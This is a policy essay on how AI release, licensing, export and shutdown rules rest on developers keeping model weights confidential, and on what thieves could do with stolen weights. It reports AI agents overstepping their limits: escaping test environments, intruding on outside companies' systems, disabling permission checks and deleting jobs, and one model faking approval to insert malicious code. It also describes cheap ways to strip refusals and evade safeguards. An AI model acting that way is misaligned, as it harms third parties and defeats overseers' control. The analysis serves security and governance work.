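# What AI release, licensing and export rules assume about the secrecy of model weights

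## What sole possession of a model's weights makes possible

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. Anyone with the weights, some accompanying code and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights to themselves.

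Much of AI governance is built around the developer having sole possession of a model's weights. Developers release new models to small groups first and ban customers who abuse them. The US government has applied export controls to models, and researchers have proposed requiring companies to get a licence before deploying one. Nearly all of these measures act on the developer, so whether they also control the model depends on who else has the weights.

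### Weights, training and inference

A modern model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. In training, the network turns an example into an output, and an algorithm measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights to shrink the error a little. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the most compute-intensive phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

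Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes a model's behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are encoded in the weights, so a person who can edit the weights can remove them with more training.

Inference is the use of the finished model. The network runs a user's question through the weights, without changing them, and produces an answer. Inference costs far less than training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. As a consequence, far more people can afford to misuse a frontier model (one near the highest level of capability of its time) than to make one, which the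 policy proposal *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls the "Proliferation Problem".

RAND treats the weights as the thing to guard because using stolen weights takes less than rebuilding them. Rebuilding them takes computing power, training data and algorithms, while using them takes only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is its layout before training begins. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

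*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can hold as a discrete file on secured servers, with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, describes developers serving their models from rented chips and shared data centres in many places. A developer with sole possession of its weights therefore rarely keeps just one copy in one place. Sole possession means weight confidentiality: nobody outside the developer and the parties it authorises holds a copy.

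### Closed and open weights

Developers offer access in steps. Some models never leave the company at all. Others sit behind an app or a website. A step further is the API (application programming interface), a channel through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model and gets answers back, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model through it as well. All of these are closed-weight models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, makes the relevant point about the API: the weights never leave the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone may download the file. (This is looser than "open source", because most such developers keep back the training code and data.)

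*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why it matters so much whether people reach a model through an API or download it. A model is information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. It is also a tool, which does useful work on the right computer. An API lets people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing some of the information and withholding the rest. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, in which case they had everything they needed to run it.

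A developer that has the only copies of a model's weights can filter what users send, alter what they get back, or swap the underlying model without asking them. *OML* (2024), which proposes a way to distribute models while keeping the owner's control, criticizes closed hosting for giving companies these powers. Open weights let people with little money study and adapt a capable model and keep sensitive data on their own machines. These are good reasons to publish some models.

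### The four powers

Shevlane's account of what a hosting developer can do sorts into four powers.

A developer that alone holds a model's weights can choose who uses the model. In June 2026 Anthropic opened its new model Fable 5 to everyone but restricted a second model, Mythos 5, to a group of partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

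A company that alone holds a model's weights can monitor how the model is used. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could study and counter jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

It can change the model. When a host repairs a flaw on its own servers, every customer gets the repair with the next request.

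A developer that alone holds a model's weights can also withdraw the model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers within hours of receiving a US government order on 12 June 2026.

A developer that publishes weights gives up all four for the published version. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, stress that nobody can retract a downloadable model and that decision-makers can no longer see who is using it and for what. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can still take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

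A developer loses the same powers when its weights are stolen as when it publishes them. A developer that plans to publish can prepare by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and testing what happens when outsiders fine-tune the model. The developer of a closed model may have done neither, because it was relying on the API for protection.

### The premise

These tools assume that the developer has the only copies of the model's weights, because a rule addressed to the developer does not govern copies held by anyone else.

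Such a rule works in two steps. The law, or the developer's own policy, settles what the company must do; the company then uses one of the four powers on the model. The second step succeeds because everyone who wants the model has to go through the company. Suppose there is another holder, meaning anyone with a working copy, lawful or not. The rule binds the developer exactly as before, and the developer may obey it to the letter, but what the rule now governs is the developer's service. The other holder's copy runs on somebody else's machine. (Copies at an authorised cloud provider count as the developer's here, since contracts and orders can reach them.)

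It makes sense to aim rules for a closed model at its developer, who controls nearly every decision. The essay *Responsibility follows control* draws a comparison with drink-driving, where the law sets limits for drivers and requires bars to hold licences they can lose, so each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews three influential proposals on model release and notes that all of them concern a developer's choices about its own interface.

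OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes Chinese censorship of AI models as depending on sole possession of the weights, just as safety rules do. A provider can keep filtering a model it hosts centrally, but people who run open Chinese weights abroad can often bypass or remove the filters.

Writers on AI governance tend to mention the premise only in passing. Shevlane lists strong defences against theft among the "obvious, preliminary methods" that structured access needs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that stolen weights may undermine governance initiatives. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that a thief can take a model before its developer deploys it. A rule that takes effect at release would then come too late, even if the developer never released the model.

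Keeping the weights confidential is necessary for this sort of control but does not guarantee it, since a jailbreak can defeat a safeguard even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. The control also becomes less useful over time. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a common view that open models trail the closed frontier by three to six months. If that is about right, keeping a model's weights secret matters most in the months before anyone can download something similar.

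Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes security reviews that put both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of protection, which is too low to stop skilled state hackers reliably.

### How stealing weights differs from stealing an object

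A person who steals weights copies them, so the developer still has them and can run its service as before. Older thefts of designs also left the owner with the original. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. China stole many of the plans, while the United States kept its own. But the thief of an aircraft design still has to build the aircraft, whereas weights are the finished product. On suitable computers, the stolen copy does what the original does, and the thief can make many more copies.

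Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. At best, the copying leaves a trace in a log. Frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to spot, but detection also depends on how closely developers monitor their systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Perrigo notes that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days. As far as the account goes, nobody stole weights, but it is hard to assume that OpenAI would have noticed someone quietly copying them when it missed this.

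The owner of stolen weights can't be sure of regaining sole possession of them, as the owner of a stolen painting could. Even if police seize the thief's hard drive, inspecting it can't prove that no other copy exists. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a study of AI persuasion, calls this a qualitative difference from other dangerous technologies, because an attacker can spread a model across the internet but can't copy centrifuges, uranium ore or drugs.

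The difference matters because regulators often borrow from fields where recall works. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models much as aircraft and medicines are licensed, opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous drug that killed over 100 people in the United States in 1937. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and recovered the remaining 234 gallons. The search was desperate, but it could end because the manufacturer had shipped a countable number of crates and the supply did not grow afterward.

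### Three theft situations

What a theft does to governance depends heavily on who ends up with the copy.

A state that steals a model's weights has reasons to guard its copy almost as closely as the developer does, and it probably has data centres to run the model on. The developer may never discover the theft. As long as the state keeps the weights secret, ordinary criminals and customers still have to use the API, so the rules keep working for everyone except that state. No domestic regulator can fine the state or order it to stop, though diplomacy or the threat of retaliation might influence it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states highest for importance among AI security priorities.

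A criminal group that uses or sells the model can remove its refusals and has none of the reputational or commercial worries that restrain a company. Each sale creates a new holder, and soon nobody, including the original thief, knows how many copies exist. But fraud and hacking leave victims, so a theft that left no trace at the developer may come to light through its effects. Criminal law applies to these holders in principle, but the police have to find them to enforce it.

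If someone posts the weights publicly, the developer will at least learn of the loss. The result resembles an open-weight release that the developer didn't choose, in which anyone with the hardware can run the model, including attackers, rival companies, and researchers who want to build defences. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so a rule meant to keep that model scarce no longer serves its purpose. Regulators, however, know about the leak and can warn the people at risk.

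One situation can turn into another, but only toward wider access. A spy can sell a state's secret copy, and someone who buys a criminal's copy can post it publicly, but no one can make a public file secret again.

### Six tools and the powers they use

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to successively wider groups, with time between stages to find and fix problems. API-only access is the hosting arrangement described above. A usage policy is the set of rules a developer sets for customers and enforces through refusals, monitoring and account bans.

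The other tools belong mainly to governments. Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending a listed item abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an American rule of January 2025 that extended these controls to certain closed weights and exempted published ones. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Licensing, which *Certified Safe* calls approval regulation, bars a firm from marketing a model, or in some versions even developing it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety tests. Shutdown powers let an authority order a developer to stop running a model or to recall one already in use.

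Each entry in the table shows how a tool uses a power, and a dash means the tool makes little or no use of it.

| Tool | Choose users | Watch use | Change the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | small groups first, then wider ones | problems that each group runs into | fixes between stages | pausing or reversing a stage |
| API-only access | accounts and vetting | records of requests | updates on the server | switching off the service |
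| Usage policies | account bans | monitoring for violations | refusals and filters | – |
| Export controls | licences by country or nationality | – | – | orders to suspend access, as in June 2026 |
| Licensing | no users before approval | checks after deployment | repairs as a condition of approval | loss of the licence |
| Shutdown powers | – | – | – | orders to stop or recall |

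## How well frontier developers protect their weights

A company might keep its weights safe from a lone hacker and an extortion gang and still lose them to a foreign intelligence service. Whether the assumption that weights stay secret holds today therefore depends on who is trying to steal them. The usual scale for describing attackers comes from RAND's 2024 study.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors for getting at a model's weights, from software flaws to bribed employees and physical break-ins. RAND found precedents for most of them in real attacks on digital systems. For the rest, it relied on experts who thought the method was likely to work or said that attackers had already used it in secret. The experts estimated how feasible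 each attack would be for five classes of attacker.

RAND classifies attack operations by the people, time and money they can draw on. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the most capable class of operation that a developer at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the developer can probably stop | Rough ceiling for such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts | one capable person, several days, $1,000 |
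| SL2 | opportunistic attacks by professionals | one capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

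The gaps between the security levels are uneven. An SL4 attacker has only ten times the budget of an SL3 attacker, but also has a state's infrastructure and intelligence services and need not fear arrest at home. From SL4 to SL5, the attacker's budget alone grows a hundredfold, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND averaged the experts' estimates, but most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and they disagreed sharply on some questions. A company's overall level also leaves out details that matter, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND warns that a developer needs a broad set of measures to avoid serious gaps.

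RAND saw one advantage for the defender. A developer's staff and servers use the weights constantly, but few of those uses require reading out the whole file, so the developer can keep the file behind an interface that runs the model without revealing the weights.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on the security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), does not say who carried out the reviews or how much of either company's systems the reviewers could see. Reviewers with limited access can miss both weaknesses and undisclosed defences, so the rating is probably best taken as approximate.

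Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

A developer at SL3 can probably stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee, so a company just below that level may have a gap that one of them could use. Press accounts tend to conclude, with good support, that the two companies are exposed to states. They also tend to conclude that the companies are safe from criminals, which is likely true of most criminal groups, but the rating does not guarantee it for the most capable ones.

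Rosen proposes that developers isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She acknowledges that these measures would slow work on new models. A developer that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals, which may be why Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

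### What Anthropic says about its own security

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, goes through the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own models and safeguards. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together zero-days (software flaws that the defender does not yet know about). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against both of those groups.

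A company has little to gain by understating its own security, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous sources. It is also consistent with their accounts of the threat from states. The comparison is less clear for insiders. Anthropic calls its protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is the company's own standard and not RAND's SL3. RAND's level covers insider threats, while Anthropic excludes the sophisticated ones. That exclusion may partly explain why a reviewer would put the company slightly below SL3.

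Anthropic's original reason for excluding states from the attackers it plans to defend against has become less convincing. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical essay on the company's safety policy, quotes the original wording, which excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, because testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Keeping a model from a state matters little if the state would gain nothing from it. But by 2026 Anthropic was withholding one model from general release because of its hacking ability, which a state hacking unit would presumably find useful.

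The same essay points to the staff of Anthropic's cloud partners, such as Amazon and Google, as a gap in the standard. Anthropic could reply that companies of that size count as highly sophisticated attackers, which the standard excludes, but several people the author consulted found that reading implausible. A security claim can therefore depend heavily on whom the developer counts as an attacker.

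The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic kept the same protections while its models improved. Anthropic's August report disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system that only its staff use and that is somewhat more capable than anything the company had put on sale. Thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

Anthropic lists ten controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, privileged cloud users have to log in again every hour, and only approved programs can run. Other controls divide the network into zones, restrict where the company may store data in the cloud, and cap how much data can leave. These measures are sensible, but an outsider can't judge how well they work because Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten without saying which six.

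### What the record of thefts can show

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 have not included one. However, RAND counted one certain case and one arguable one in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, close to GPT-4 in performance, which appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

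Both leaks became known because somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. The public record therefore gives strong reason to believe that nobody has posted the weights of a current closed frontier model. It gives weaker reason to believe that no criminal group is selling one, because sellers have to advertise to someone and victims may notice. It provides very little evidence about theft by states, which can keep a stolen model secret.

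A lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would notice 30 percent of state thefts and make half of those public. Then 85 percent of state thefts would never be disclosed. Someone who put the chance that a state had stolen a certain model at 50 percent, and then heard of no theft, should lower that estimate only to about 46 percent. Silence should reassure them more than that only if they believe developers are very good at noticing theft and quick to admit it.

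Events in 2026 do not support that belief. In July Anthropic announced that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic itself found the intrusions only when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review more than 141,000 test records.

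The *Risk Report* also describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose use of AI the company did not monitor, set an agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents from the deletions. If one of them had copied a file instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert anyone.

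None of this is evidence that a theft has happened. An organisation that fails to spot a stray AI agent may still be good at detecting theft of its weights, which are a large file kept in known places. But rules that assume sole possession require that no theft has happened, which is a much stronger claim than that no theft is known.

### When theft would be cheap and routine

The reviews suggest that a capable state could steal frontier weights. Whether such theft is cheap or routine is a separate question. Neither term has an agreed definition, but both could be defined in measurable terms.

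If an attempted theft costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average spending per successful theft is *C* divided by *p*, which can be compared with what the developer spent to make the model. For a model that cost $500 million to develop, an operation at the $10 million ceiling of RAND's state class would spend an average of $40 million per successful theft if it had a one in four chance of success. That is 8 percent of the development cost. A criminal operation at the SL3 ceiling of $1 million with the same odds would spend an average of $4 million, or under 1 percent.

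One percent seems a reasonable threshold for calling a theft cheap. Below it, a theft costs a few million dollars, which a rich criminal group could hope to earn back. States are less sensitive to price. A government that wants a frontier model and can't train one would consider 8 percent a good deal, so the odds of success probably matter more to it than the cost.

Theft of weights should count as routine if attackers obtain most new frontier models within, say, three months of the end of training. Timing matters because open models trail the closed frontier by months, so a copy obtained a year after training is worth much less than one obtained in the first weeks. A single theft would not count as routine, though it could still do serious damage.

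The remaining measure is how long a developer takes to detect a theft. If detection takes longer than copying the file, the theft succeeds. If it takes longer than the model stays ahead of its open rivals, regulators and the company will have treated the weights as secret for the model's whole useful life.

There is very little public evidence on any of this. RAND's budgets are upper limits on what a class of attacker can spend, not estimates of what stealing weights would cost, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies has figures on how often attempts succeed. A few detection times are available from other kinds of incidents. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. They took no weights. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August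 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had been accessible for roughly two weeks.

Nobody can show that theft of frontier weights is cheap and routine today, but it would be just as hard to rule this out, at least for the few states that could mount an SL4 or SL5 operation.

### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. A frontier model takes up a terabyte or more, and a remote thief has to move all of it out through that network. At 1 gigabit per second, transferring one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish in an evening after the staff have left. If the developer caps the connection at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 9.3 days.

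A cap like this interferes little with ordinary service because a language model's answers are small. At roughly four bytes per token, a terabyte of text is 250 billion tokens. But a big provider may well send out that much in total, so a single limit for the whole company would be too loose. The limits have to apply to the particular machines that hold the weights. They also need exceptions, since developers have legitimate reasons to move weights quickly between data centres, and the cap offers no protection where an exception applies.

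A cap on outbound data and an alarm work only together, because stretching a theft to nine days helps only if someone notices it in that time. The contractors with the stolen key had access for longer than that. The comparison is a little unfair, because a server that sends data out at its maximum rate for a week looks much stranger than an API key in use, and a company that sets a cap will presumably watch for machines that keep hitting it.

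The cap also doesn't stop a thief with physical access, who can carry out a terabyte on a matchbox-sized drive. Researchers found in 2026 that a thief could compress stolen weights far more than developers normally do, so the waiting times above are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

### Which way the balance is moving

Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder, and the August report gives three reasons. First, the company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to target. Second, models improve faster than defences mature. Third, Anthropic has been making it harder to get at its models' abilities in other ways, by checking customers' identities and by hindering distillation (training one model on another's answers). This makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

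AI also reduces the people and money needed for an attack. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes real misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. RAND's scale sorts attackers largely by how many people they have and for how long. But if an AI system can do much of the work of ten professionals, a group with a small budget can attempt what used to require a large budget. A developer whose defences stay the same then has more groups to defend against, even though its rating hasn't changed.

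It is harder to say how far this has gone. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that two OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's servers. According to Xinhua, the Anthropic models that entered three organisations used weak passwords and services that required no login. That is alarming for the average company, but it is little evidence about the security of a frontier developer that requires hardware keys and two approvals.

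A more relevant test comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, with internet access and without the models' usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which turned out to be the wrong one, and used a second account to fake approval for the change. Attackers can get into even well-defended companies by tampering with their suppliers' software, and Rosen wants the labs to guard better against this.

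Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that the models in both sets of incidents were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards for testing. An ordinary customer would not get the same behaviour through the API, but someone with a stolen copy could get it by removing the safeguards. A successful theft could therefore give the thief a better tool for further thefts.

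The same skills help defenders. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026 as part of a bug-hunting programme. When a bug hunter finds a flaw, the company can repair it before a thief uses it. A developer also has some lasting advantages, because it can search its own code before putting it into service, with more computing power than most attackers will ever have. A state may have the computing power, but it usually has to work from outside.

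AI can also help detect intruders, though coverage so far is uneven. Anthropic uses its models to monitor its staff's AI agents, but it reviews some kinds of traffic in full and others hardly at all. The cyber incidents that led it to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic that it sampled at a rate of 0.2 percent. Even reviewing all the agents' traffic would not catch a human thief who used no AI on Anthropic's systems.

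Anthropic plans to fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and to keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious insiders. It aims to finish both by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. Thezvi finds only marginal progress in the August report and doubts that the company is close.

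## What a thief can do with a stolen copy

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets everything the model could do on the day of the theft, and the developer has none of the four powers over that copy. The thief also gets an advantage that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists for open weights, which is that a provider can't change or retire a model people already rely on.

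The thief still has to supply chips, electricity and the software that connects a model to a browser or a command line, though free versions of that software exist. The weights also don't include the training data or the methods for building the next version, so the thief doesn't get the developer's later improvements.

### Chips and rent

To answer at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. Large models are commonly run at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, so a model with a trillion weights (also called parameters) needs 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server with eight of them has 1,128. The remaining 128 gigabytes hold intermediate results for the text being processed, which take up more memory as conversations get longer or more numerous.

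In October 2026 an H200 chip rented for $4.59 an hour, according to *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), a price guide from Jarvislabs, which rents them out. Eight cost about $37 an hour, or $27,000 for a month of continuous use. The largest cloud companies charged a little over twice as much. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists an eight-chip server from the cloud company CoreWeave at $50.44 an hour. Buying the chips would have cost a thief $30,000 to $40,000 each in November 2025, according to Jarvislabs' *H200 Price Guide* (2025). Eight would have cost $240,000 to $320,000, as much as renting them for nine to twelve months at $27,000 a month.

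Closed developers rarely disclose the size of their models, so the table uses two open models for comparison. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of GLM-5.3, made by Moonshot's rival Z.ai.

| Model | Memory at 8 bits per weight | H200 chips | Rent per hour at $4.59 a chip |
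|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 320 billion parameters | 320 GB | 3 | $14 |
| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 8 | $37 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 2,800 GB | 24 | $110 |

Twenty chips would hold Kimi K3 with only 20 gigabytes to spare, so the table uses three full servers. Storing the weights at 4 bits each halves the memory needed, with some loss of quality, and lets a trillion-parameter model fit on four chips.

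GLM-5.3, the smallest model in the table, may be the most worrying. It fits on three chips, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could build complete software exploits on its own in tests by Anthropic researchers.

Anyone who could afford to steal a model's weights can afford to run the copy. Finding chips to rent may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares finding computing power in early 2026 to booking tickets on the last flight out. Renting also leaves account and payment records, though criminals have long rented servers under false names.

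### One copy or thousands of agents

One server can do a fair amount of harm. AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and allows 100 million tokens per attempt. Suppose a rented server running a stolen trillion-parameter model processes 10,000 tokens a second, input and output combined. It could then make eight or nine full-length attempts a day, at about $100 each.

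AISI estimated that such an attempt costs about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On these assumptions, a thief saves no money by running a stolen model instead of paying for an account. The thief does gain a model that no company monitors and that will not refuse instructions. For a gang that picks its victims one at a time, a few attempts a day may be enough.

Running thousands of agents at once requires far more hardware. At the same speed, 5,000 agents that each use 100 million tokens a day would need about 580 servers, or about 4,600 chips. Those chips would cost $140 million to $185 million to buy, or half a million dollars a day to rent. Few criminal groups have that kind of money, and a rental of that size would attract attention.

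A state can obtain the 4,600 chips in the example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, against 72 percent to the United States. China's share is far more than 4,600 chips. American export controls on chips limit how many copies China could run, since every chip that serves a stolen model is unavailable for other uses, but smugglers evade the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At the prices above, $160 million would buy 4,000 to 5,300 H200s, roughly the number in the example.

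A state might run many copies of a stolen model to do AI research. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that if China stole a system able to automate research and development, China's energy supply and willingness to build at scale could tip the balance of technological power in its favor. Their argument depends on how many copies China could run, so it applies much less to a gang with one server.

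Criminals can make money from a stolen model without having a large number of chips by selling the weights. This takes one upload, and the buyer then has to find the chips to run the model. To sell access instead, the criminals would have to pay for and run a hosting business while hiding from the police.

### Why refusals do not survive possession

A stolen copy runs without the filters and account bans that surround a hosted model, because these aren't part of the weights. It still has the refusals it was trained to give, but the thief can remove them with further training.

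*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta published in 2023. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of adjusting every weight. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the same job on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $3,000. Another team needed only about a hundred training examples to undo safety training.

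Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can attack its refusals in the same way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes from this that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. The objection is partly fair, but a company that hosts the model can notice the attempt and close the customer's account, which it can't do when a thief fine-tunes a stolen copy.

As of 2025, researchers had tried but failed to build refusals that resist retraining. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the UK institute's finding that a few dozen training examples could remove the safeguards within minutes. Official evaluations from 2026 give no sign that this has changed. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open models, but that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

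A thief often doesn't need to retrain a model to get past its refusals. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and got past the refusals by asking again. Z.ai did more to prevent misuse of GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it trained the model to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic, which ran these tests, competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in the comparison. It also tested Claude with protections that a thief's copy would lack.

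A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which leaves little for a thief to unlock. That may work for parts of biology. It seems unlikely to work for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a company that wants to sell its model to security teams needs the model to have those skills.

### How a stolen copy ages

The advantage of having a stolen model shrinks over time. Developers release better models, defenders use them to fix the flaws an older model could find, and eventually anyone can download an equally good model. The last of these is the easiest to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind,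 and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data. On hacking, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3. A stolen copy of a newly released model would therefore stay ahead of any downloadable model for about three to ten months, depending on what the thief wants it for.

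These gaps are much shorter than they used to be. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) quotes a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi points out that the lag is now fewer months, but "the months are denser now".

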